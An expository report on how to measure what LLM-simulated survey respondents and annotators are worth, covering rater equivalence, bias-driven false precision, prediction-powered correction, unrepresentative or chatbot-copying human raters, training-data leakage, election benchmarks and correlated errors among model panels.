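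Resnick and colleagues' Anonymous Bayesian Combiner learns better forecasts from the data. If a panel gives two "offensive" answers and one "not offensive", the combiner looks up what the next rater said about other items with the same three answers. If 90% of those raters said "offensive", it forecasts a 90% chance that the next rater will say so here. Unlike Dawid–Skene, it ignores who gave which answer, so it does not weight raters, and it does not assume a true label. Resnick and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, this combiner gives panels the best possible expected score under any proper scoring rule. The system's rater equivalence is therefore lowest when panels are combined this way.

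With few items, the estimate of rater equivalence is too high on average because the power curve flattens as panels grow. In the example, the crowd's true value is 2.2. If the sample of items by chance makes the crowd's score 0.04 worse, the estimate falls by 1.3, to 0.9, but if it makes the score 0.04 better, the estimate rises by 2.3, to 4.5. The bias disappears as items are added.

Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three existing systems.

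| What people judged | System | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack | Classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit | 7.63 |
| Whether a reported news event is "certainly accurate" | Classifier using linguistic cues | 0.48 |
| Which of two images they prefer | The images' net upvotes on Reddit | 2.39 |

The Wikipedia figure applies after the classifier's probabilities are adjusted to match observed frequencies. Without that adjustment, the classifier is worth only 4.24 raters. The uncertainty is also large, because the curve is nearly flat at that point. The classifier's developers had found that it did better than three people and worse than five, but they scored it against a ten-person majority and used a sample with more comments from blocked users.

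An earlier evaluation of the news classifier had reported precision and recall of 50% to 75%, but its rater equivalence was only 0.48. This means that one could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest. In the Reddit study, most images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet their net votes gave less information about people's preferences than asking three people would. Using raw splits as the combiner would have raised the rater equivalence in that study from 2.39 to 11.41.

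An evaluator can apply the method to a synthetic crowd by using the crowd's distribution of answers as the forecast. CrowdLLM's test on musical instruments has enough ratings per product for panels of up to 19 people, but its labelling tests have too few held-out ratings per item for a useful curve.

### False precision

The second conversion concerns estimates for a population. Suppose 54% of people support a proposal, but support in a synthetic crowd tends towards 50%, four percentage points too low. An analyst who treats *n* simulated answers like a random sample of people would report a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). The last column gives the probability that the resulting interval contains the true 54%, based on a formula in Hou and Wang (2026), *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*.

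| Simulated answers | Reported margin | Chance of containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 87% |
| 156 | ±7.8 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 28% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | practically 0 |

With 1,000 or 10,000 answers, an interval centred on 50% excludes the true value of 54%. The interval from 1,000 answers contains the true value 28% of the time, but only because random variation sometimes moves the crowd's average towards it. At about 156 answers, the standard error equals the four-point bias, and with more answers than that, most of the error is bias.

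### Choosing how many answers to simulate

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, limit the number of simulated answers so that the intervals contain the human value as often as they should. Their method needs a set of earlier questions that people have already answered and that resemble the new one. For a 95% interval, it works as follows:

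1. Simulate many answers to each earlier question.
2. Calculate an interval from the first *k* simulated answers to each question, widened by a fixed factor.
3. Count how often these intervals miss the average of the human answers.
4. Choose the largest *k* for which the miss rate is at most 2.5%, both at *k* and at every smaller number.
5. Simulate *k* answers to the new question and report the widened interval.

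The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages contain sampling error. If the population's true value lies above an interval, the human sample's average will be above that value about half the time, so the interval will miss the average too. The observed miss rate is therefore at least about half the real one, and limiting it to 2.5% limits the real rate to about 5%.

The intervals must be widened because, as the table above shows, ordinary intervals from a biased crowd fall short of 95% coverage at any crowd size. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues widen them so that *k* answers give roughly the same interval as *k*/2 would without widening. They therefore report *k*/2 as the number of people the model is worth. The model can be thought of as containing that many real people, one of whom answers each query.

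They tested eight models on two datasets. The first has 385 opinion questions from Pew's survey panel, each with at least 400 human answers, and the target was the average answer on a scale from −1 to 1. The second has 412 multiple-choice maths questions from the learning platform Eedi, each with at least 100 answers from pupils, and the target was the share of pupils who answer correctly. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o did best and was worth about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the maths questions, no model was worth more than about 20 people.

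The figure of 58 is hard to take literally because it depends on the type of interval. Huang and colleagues used a conservative formula that is valid for small samples. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the formula gives a margin of about 0.59 for 116 answers, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary poll of 58 people. Wider intervals miss less often, so the method allows more simulated answers. For the maths questions, the margin would be at least 52 percentage points with 40 answers, which makes the interval nearly useless. The numbers are better suited to comparing models and subjects than to deciding how many interviews to cut.

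Coverage is also averaged over questions, so it can be much lower for some of them. In an example from Hou and Wang, the intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for nine tenths of the questions and 59% of the time for the rest, which averages to 95%. The theoretical guarantee is weaker still, because it accounts for chance in the choice of earlier questions. With the 231 questions used for calibration in each opinion experiment, the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 95% interval is only about 86%, although the observed miss rates were close to or below their targets.

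### A simpler count, and how it differs from rater equivalence

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use average squared error instead of intervals:

worth in people = average variance of one person's answer / average squared error of the simulator

Both averages are taken over a set of questions and sum over the answer options. A crowd that is always off by four points near 50% is worth about 155 people, almost the same as the 156 answers at which its standard error equals its bias.

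Each of sixteen current models was worth between 6 and 23 people on 961 older survey questions, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026. Twelve of the models also predicted which of four AI responses people prefer, a task closer to labelling, and each was worth between 5 and 14 annotators. Combining models hardly helped because they make similar errors. Together, the sixteen were worth only 25 people on the older questions, compared with the 207 they would have been worth if their errors had been unrelated.

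The strongest model's 23 and GPT-4o's 58 come from different surveys and definitions, so the lower number doesn't show that the strongest model simulates people less well. The older surveys include many from Africa and Latin America, where all the models do worse. On Pew questions alone, the strongest model was worth 79 people. When Bang and colleagues applied a formula from Huang and colleagues' theory to their own data, they got either about half as many people as with their own measure or about the same number, depending on how many of the worst errors the formula had to cover.

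The figure of 23 people also applies only on average across questions. The tenth of the questions that the strongest model answered least accurately accounted for half of its squared error, so its answer to any one question may be much less accurate than a poll of 23 people.

An evaluator needs many human answers to measure a high worth. CrowdLLM's average ratings of beauty products have a root-mean-square error of 0.26 stars when compared with the average ratings of about 25 people per product. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 stars, CrowdLLM is worth about 63 people per product after subtracting the sampling error in the human averages. The figure rises to 144 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and is infinite with 1.3 because sampling error then accounts for all of the measured error.

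Rater equivalence and effective sample size can diverge because errors on single items may or may not cancel across items. Suppose a synthetic crowd overestimates the share of people who find a comment offensive by four points on each of 10,000 comments that split people roughly in half. On any one comment, it is about as accurate as the raw split of 150 raters, so matching it on every comment would take 1.5 million ratings. But its estimate of how often people find these comments offensive overall is also four points too high, and about 150 ratings in total, spread over randomly chosen comments, would be as accurate. If the crowd were instead too high on some comments and too low on others, its errors would largely cancel, and its overall estimate could be worth thousands of ratings.

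### Correcting the crowd with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a human sample to estimate the crowd's error on the question at hand and then corrects for it. The simplest version is

estimate = average prediction for many profiles + average of (answer − prediction) for the people asked

Suppose the crowd predicts 50% support across 10,000 profiles drawn from the population. The researcher then asks 100 real people, and 55 say yes. The crowd's predictions for the same 100 people average 51%, which is four points too low, so the researcher adds four points to the original 50% and estimates 54% support.

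This removes the bias, but it also shows how little precision the simulated answers added. The margin shrinks only if the crowd's predictions are higher for people who say yes than for those who say no. Otherwise it stays at about ±10 points, the same as for 100 people without a crowd, even though 10,000 simulated answers would suggest ±1 point.

In a worked example by Hou and Wang, predictions and answers have a correlation of 0.6, and the researcher has 100 human answers and 900 further profiles. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 148 people. At a correlation of 0.2, similar to that of the Columbia digital twins in the previous section, 100 people would be worth at most 104. A model that predicts the same percentage for everyone adds nothing, because the correction cancels its predictions exactly.

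The example gives the predictions a weight of 0.9 because full weight can add more noise than it removes. In a dietary intake study reviewed by Hou and Wang, a tuned weight made the estimate as precise as one from a human sample about 14% larger, but full weight made it less precise than the human answers alone.

Bang and colleagues average the human and simulated results, counting the simulator as extra respondents. When they set the weights on six survey programmes and tested them on a seventh, 100 people plus a combination of models were as accurate as 123 people alone. This works even if the model gives everyone the same prediction, but it relies on the model's errors being about as large as on past questions, and some of the bias remains. Prediction-powered inference is safer for a single important question because it measures the model's error on that question.

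### CrowdLLM's confidence interval

Lin and colleagues restate the theorem behind prediction-powered inference and then derive an interval of their own for CrowdLLM. It is centred on the crowd's uncorrected average, and its 95% margin is

ε₀ + 1.96 × √((model randomness + variance of the deviations)/*N* + variance of the residuals/*n*)

*N* is the number of simulated participants and *n* the number of people who answered the item. The residuals are the differences between people's answers and their simulated counterparts' answers. ε₀ is an upper bound on the typical size of a residual, so it also covers the crowd's bias.

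| | Prediction-powered inference | CrowdLLM's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of bias | Estimates and removes it | Widens the interval by ε₀ |
| Human answers | A random sample that played no part in training | Answers from the training data |
| Profiles | Drawn from the target population | Drawn from the target population |
| Further conditions | Enough answers for a normal approximation | Large *n* and *N*, and a known bound on the training error |

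CrowdLLM's interval can be far too wide. Suppose the residuals on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1, with 100 people and 10,000 simulated participants. Prediction-powered inference then has a margin of about 0.2 points. CrowdLLM's ε₀ must be at least 1, so its margin is at least 1.2, and asking more people cannot bring it below 1. This is because ε₀ includes all the differences between individuals, which largely cancel in an average.

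The interval can also be too narrow, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. In the extreme case, a belief generator that memorised all *n* answers would have zero residuals. The margin would then shrink towards zero as more simulated participants were added, even though an average of *n* people still has sampling error. The guarantee therefore also requires residuals in the training data to be about as large as they would be for new people.

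The remedy is to keep some human answers out of training and use them for the correction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sets no universal minimum for how many are needed, since that depends on how much answers vary, how many people respond and which subgroup is of interest. In the offensiveness study, each comment has too few held-out ratings to correct its individual estimate, but the roughly 2,600 held-out ratings together could correct an estimate of the comments' average offensiveness. Only about 52 people gave those ratings, so the margin of error would have to be calculated with each person's ratings treated as a group.

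## When the human data are flawed, known to the model, or missing

A larger human sample reduces sampling error, but it does not help if the wrong people answered, if they copied their answers from a chatbot, or if the model had already been exposed to the results.

### Raters from the wrong population

In *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”* (2015), Sen, Giesel and colleagues asked 72 scholars and 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related on a scale from 0 to 4. Some pairs were everyday words, and others came from history, biology and psychology. The groups produced significantly different gold standards, although many researchers had assumed that Turk workers would give much the same labels as anyone else. People who knew more about a subject tended to see more connections. Algorithms that matched the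 Turk workers well did significantly worse against the groups of scholars, and had particular trouble matching psychologists, even after training on experts' ratings. Sen and colleagues still consider Turk workers suitable for tasks that need only widely shared knowledge.

A mismatched rater pool can reverse a ranking. Suppose 40% of younger adults and 70% of older adults find a comment offensive, and the population has equal numbers of each. The true split is then 55/45. If 80 of 100 raters are younger, the panel will split 46/54 on average. Measured against that panel, a synthetic crowd that answers 55/45 appears to be off by 0.09 even though it matches the population, while a crowd that answers 46/54 appears perfect. The majority label also changes from "offensive" to "not offensive".

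Weighting can correct this. Each rater's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, which gives 0.625 for younger raters (0.5/0.8) and 2.5 for older ones (0.5/0.2). The weighted split is again 55/45 on average. An evaluator who scores the crowd against one rater at a time can apply the same weights to the scores. The cost is precision, because 20 people now supply half of the result. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the approximate loss:

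effective number of raters = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, this is 100²/156.25, so the panel of 100 is about as informative as 64 raters with equal weights.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends weights of this kind for training data. It advises developers to find out which characteristics affect both who becomes an annotator and how they label, collect them from their annotators, and compare them with a census or a good survey. In its experiments, models that predict offensive language performed worse after training on unrepresentative pools of annotators. Repeating some annotators' labels until the pool matched the population made the predicted probabilities more accurate. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

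Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it uses. Older people who label comments for money may be harder to offend than other older people, and weighting by age cannot correct for that. Weighting also cannot make up for a group that has no raters. The voters in the Zurich experiment were all university students, so a synthetic crowd that matched them perfectly could still misjudge what the city's pensioners want.

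Scoring each group separately doesn't require knowing population shares, and it shows which groups the crowd represents badly. Resnick and colleagues recommend collecting labels from every group whose judgments differ systematically. But small groups have high noise floors. In the example, even a perfect simulator would be 0.08 away from the 20 older raters on average, and only 0.04 from the 80 younger ones. An evaluator who expects to report group scores should recruit extra people from small groups at the start.

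### Raters who use AI

Some raters use a chatbot to answer for them. In a series of surveys with 250 participants, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on the platform Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking participants not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced the problem but did not necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording and analysing keystrokes, which helps with written answers but less with tick-box ratings, because these involve little typing.

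When human raters copy answers from a chatbot, the test favours synthetic crowds that run on the same model, because it partly compares the model with itself. Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment offensive, but 30% of the raters copy a chatbot that calls it offensive. The measured share of "offensive" answers rises to 72% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3). A synthetic crowd that runs on that chatbot and unanimously answers "offensive" then matches a random rater 72% of the time instead of 60%, while a simulator that reproduces the true split appears to be off by 12 percentage points.

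Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, try to detect such workers from their answers alone. They use peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by how much their answers reveal about other workers' answers. Counting matches would reward someone who always gives the most common answer, so an older method called correlated agreement subtracts the matches between a worker's answer to one question and a colleague's answer to a different question. A worker who always gives the same answer matches colleagues equally often on the same question and on different ones, and so scores 0.

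Chatbot users can still score well under the older method, because their answers depend on the question and resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues add a step in which whoever commissioned the labels puts the questions to a language model as well. The score then compares only questions to which the model gave the same answer:

1. Pick a question that the worker and a colleague both answered.
2. Pick another question that the colleague answered and to which the model gave the same answer as to the first.
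3. Add a point if the worker's answer to the first question agrees with the colleague's answer to it.
4. Subtract a point if the worker's answer to the first question agrees with the colleague's answer to the second.
5. Average the result over many such pairs of questions.

With two options, agreeing means giving the same answer. With more options, two answers agree if they occur together more often than expected by chance.

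Suppose a model calls half of a set of comments offensive. Of these, half offend 80% of people and half offend 40%. Of the comments it calls harmless, half offend 20% of people and half offend 60%. The table gives the expected scores.

| Worker and colleague | Correlated agreement | Zhang and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| One honest, one copying the model | 0.10 | 0 |
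| Both copying the model | 0.50 | 0 |

The older method scores a copier as highly as an honest worker, and higher if the colleague copies too. In the new version, the copier's points cancel. A copier always answers "offensive" to comments that the model calls offensive, and an honest colleague gives the same answer 60% of the time, whether the comment is the same one or another from that group. Two honest workers match on 60% of shared comments but only 52% of different ones, because both respond to differences between comments that the model's labels do not capture.

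These zeros assume that copiers submit exactly the answers that the requester got from the model. Copiers may instead use another model, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is nearly immune to any form of cheating if copied answers contain almost no information about each other or the truth beyond what the requester's model answers provide. This condition generally failed in their tests. If workers answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, a weaker condition is enough. Honest answers must contain more information about each other than copied answers contain about honest ones or other copies. This generally held when the requester and the copiers used the same model. If requesters do not know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping the lowest.

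They tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced up to 20% of workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, up to 20% with cheats who guessed, and up to 20% with cheats who gave the most common label nearly every time. The table shows the chance that a random original worker scores higher than a random cheat, so 0.5 means the method does no better than a coin toss.

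| Task | Zhang and colleagues' version | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Offensiveness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The extra step makes a large difference only in the last row, where it also prevents the worst failures. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or lower, so it tended to rank cheats above honest workers. The tests treat all the original workers as honest, which may not be true. At most a fifth of the workers copied a language model, so the tests provide no evidence about a pool like the one Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, where most answers were AI-assisted.

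Evaluators should hesitate to delete every reader with a low score. An honest reader who happens to agree with the model about every comment scores 0, and so does one whose taste is unrelated to anyone else's. Deleting the first makes the synthetic crowd look worse than it is, and deleting the second removes a genuine minority view. It is safer to use the scores to judge a whole pool of readers. If most scores are near zero, the evaluator should recruit elsewhere.

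### Answers the model may have seen

Language models learn from text that includes news reports of polls, academic articles and public datasets, so a model may have learned the results if the human answers were online before its training data ended. Verasight notes that Argyle and colleagues (2023) matched the vote choices of American survey respondents 90% of the time, using surveys from 2012 to 2020. A high score on old surveys could come from either a general ability to infer opinions from a person's traits or memory of published results.

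The difference matters because people want to use synthetic crowds for questions that nobody has asked yet. Suppose a model has memorized the exact published results of 80 out of 100 old questions and misses the other 20 by 12 points each. Its average error on the old questions is 2.4 points, but on new questions it will be 12.

A survey fielded after the model's cutoff, the date its training data end, removes this advantage as long as the model cannot search the web. The evaluator should record the exact model version and store its answers before anyone publishes the human results, as Bafna and colleagues did for the Baltimore survey. If the questions are old, a model that repeats last year's figure will still seem to predict a new survey well, because support for a familiar policy may change by only two or three points in a year. Including last year's result as a baseline shows how much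 the model adds, and new questions make the test harder still.

CrowdLLM's tests do not meet this standard. Both the offensiveness ratings and the Zurich votes were public before Google released Gemma 3 in 2025. Memorisation probably did not help with the Zurich vote, since the projects the language model favoured were no more popular with the students than a random selection. The offensiveness results would need a separate check, ideally with new comments and raters.

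### Election results as the reference

When human answers predict an event, its outcome can replace the survey as the reference. Verasight's test on the 2026 US Senate races had this advantage, and it also avoided leakage because the firm fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election.

For each of 14 states, Verasight drew 1,000 simulated voters from 21 million population cells, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each simulated voter was to choose each candidate. The comparison used polling averages from the same day and preliminary election results. The third row of the table is not in Verasight's report but follows from the first two, because the mean squared error equals the squared average lean plus the variance around that average.

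| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Removing the lean closes about half of the gap between the two methods. A lean in one direction probably has causes that affect many states at once, so the 14 races provide less evidence than 14 independent tests would. Adjusting the simulated voters to the 2024 result may have contributed to the lean, although the ordinary polls leaned the same way. Some voters may also have changed their minds in the last five weeks, which would count as an error for both methods even if they had measured opinion perfectly at the time.

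Verasight sells human surveys, and it also built the synthetic system that lost. Another company's system might have done better. But Verasight published the method and the individual error figures, and anyone can check the forecasts against the official count.

Because ballots are secret, a vote count can check only the total, and errors in different groups can cancel out unnoticed. Verasight therefore used another survey, the CNN Voter Poll, to check the groups. The synthetic voters mostly reproduced the direction of the differences between groups (a correlation of 0.79) but understated their size. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

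Even a perfect election forecast would not validate a synthetic crowd's opinions on other subjects. Party identification strongly predicts how people vote in a US Senate race, and the simulated voters were given that information. It is much less useful for predicting what people think of a shampoo, a joke or a new tram line. Election forecasts also depend on who votes, so a crowd could describe everyone's opinions correctly and still miss the result, or get the result right because two errors cancelled. Verasight considers elections close to a best case for the method. If that is correct, a failed election forecast would be a reason to doubt the method on less familiar questions.

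### Agreement among models

If no human answers exist, an evaluator may be tempted to let other models supply them. The AI-CROWD protocol does this for content analysis, in which researchers sort large numbers of texts into categories. De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, describe four steps:

1. Define the categories clearly and prepare the texts.
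2. Have 10 to 15 models from different developers label every text, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. Continue only if alpha is above 0.6. A value above 0.8 indicates strong reliability.
3. Take the majority vote as the label.
4. Measure how often each model agrees with the majority, and how divided the models are, giving more weight to those that agree with it more often.

De-Marcos and colleagues call the resulting labels an approximation of the truth and say that agreement does not prove validity. They tested the protocol with 11 models on 1,000 texts from each of four existing human-labeled datasets.

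| Task | Alpha among the models | Majority vote matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.91 | 95.2% |
| Topic of a news item | 0.90 | 87.4% |
| Reason for a citation in a scientific paper | 0.68 | 78.4% |

The models agreed almost equally well about film reviews and news topics, but the majority vote was wrong more than twice as often on the news items. On average, a model differed from the majority on only about 5% of the news items, while the majority differed from the human labels on about 13%. Some human labels may be mistaken, as de-Marcos and colleagues point out, but alpha still did not reflect the difference in error rates between the two tasks.

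Agreement with the majority was also a poor guide to which model was best at the news task. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth of the 11 models on agreement with the majority but first on agreement with the human labels. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model closest to the majority, ranked sixth against the human labels. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.01 (calculated from the published scores). The two rankings were much more alike on the other three tasks, but a researcher without human labels would not know whether they were alike on a given task.

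These are also easy conditions for the protocol. The datasets are old and public, so the models may have seen the labels in training, and most of the tasks have an answer that careful readers would accept. A majority vote among models might identify a sports article correctly, but it cannot establish what share of the public finds a joke funny.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The human data came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human answers for every item, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct. Each model thus had a list of right and wrong answers for 1,000 items. Kohli correlated these lists for all 36 pairs of models and put the average correlation, *r*, into another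 formula by Kish:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models. Nine models provide nine votes if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but only one if they always err on the same items (*r* = 1). The measured *r* was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task in which the models chose the more plausible of two explanations.

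| | Sentence pairs, set 1 | Sentence pairs, set 2 | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes of a human panel | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the models' majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The majority vote did no better than the best single model, and in some cases did worse, but the best model can't be identified without human labels. On the first set, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

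Nine effective votes is too strict a standard, because people and models are both more likely to err on hard items. For the same reason, the human panels, simulated by drawing ten of the 100 answers per item, fell well short of ten effective votes. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items on which people were about equally divided. This left an average correlation of 0.060, which corresponds to about six votes. Items that divide people therefore explain the drop from nine votes to six, and other shared errors explain most of the drop from six to about two.

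On contested items, an "error" may only mean that the models share a minority reading, but the effective number was still just 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Changing the prompt or the temperature hardly affected this number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either, and the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models could be more alike or less alike, so anyone who relies on a panel should measure the effective number again, which requires human labels.

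Models sometimes err in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Counting feedback as invalid when as few as four models objected raised this to 30.9%, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the number four. The most accurate method estimated each model's bias from outputs that people had already checked. With five human-checked sets of outputs, its largest error in estimating the share of a system's feedback that was valid was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule.

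A synthetic crowd usually runs on a language model with many of the same habits as the panel, so scoring it against the panel's majority would reward those shared habits and penalise it for resembling people where people and models differ. Disagreement within the panel is more useful because it can show which items to send to human raters first. In Kohli's first test, the majority was right on 91% of the items on which the panel was unanimous and on 63% of the rest.

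### Checks that need few or no human answers

A more modest approach is to look for results that cannot be right, whatever people think. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two such checks for developers deciding whether a simulation is worth testing on a large human sample. They tried the checks on 160 claims that fact-checkers might review. The models rated each claim's potential to harm particular groups on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman or as an average person.

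Their first check concerns logic. If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the average for the whole population cannot be 5. The weak version requires only that the average lie between the two groups. The strong version also requires one fixed mixture of men and women to explain all the claims on a topic:

average = *w* × men's average + (1 − *w*) × women's average

Suppose the simulated averages on one claim are 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 for everyone. Half the population must then be male. If the averages on the next claim are 3, 5 and 3.2, 90% must be male. Each set of averages is possible alone, but the two cannot describe the same population.

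Neumann and colleagues ran this check on 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average opinion. Only 12 passed the weak version when at least 80% of the claims had to be consistent, and 19 passed the strong version. The weak version can be unfair to a model that simulates no difference between men and women. If all three averages are equal, random variation will put the general average in the middle only a third of the time. A failure is therefore more convincing when the simulated groups clearly differ.

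The logical check is also uninformative for a synthetic crowd that calculates its overall result from its participants, as CrowdLLM does, because an average of simulated men and women always lies between the averages of the two groups. The check is useful when an operator asks a model directly for the opinion of "the public" and separately for the opinions of groups.

The second check compares simulated differences with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should give similar ratings to harmless claims such as "A circle is round", and different ratings to claims about abortion. None of nine models met both expectations. GPT-4 showed no difference on either kind of claim, while the GPT-3.5 models showed differences on both. GPT-4.1 failed on the harmless claims because of a gap of 0.12 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes. Deciding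 in advance how small a gap counts as negligible, as in an equivalence test, would avoid such failures. Expectations can be wrong, and a developer who expects a stereotype may reject a simulation for not reproducing it.

Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on human ratings of 40 claims. The model then met every expectation, but the share of weak logical tests it passed fell from 44% to 19%.

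Failing these checks is a good reason to stop or to change the method before paying for a survey. Neumann and colleagues think passing them shows only that a method is viable enough to test further. In their small human sample of about 1,600 ratings, women rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points higher than men did. Yet GPT-4.1 passed the abortion check with a gap of 0.4 points, and one version of GPT-3.5 passed with a gap of 3.4.
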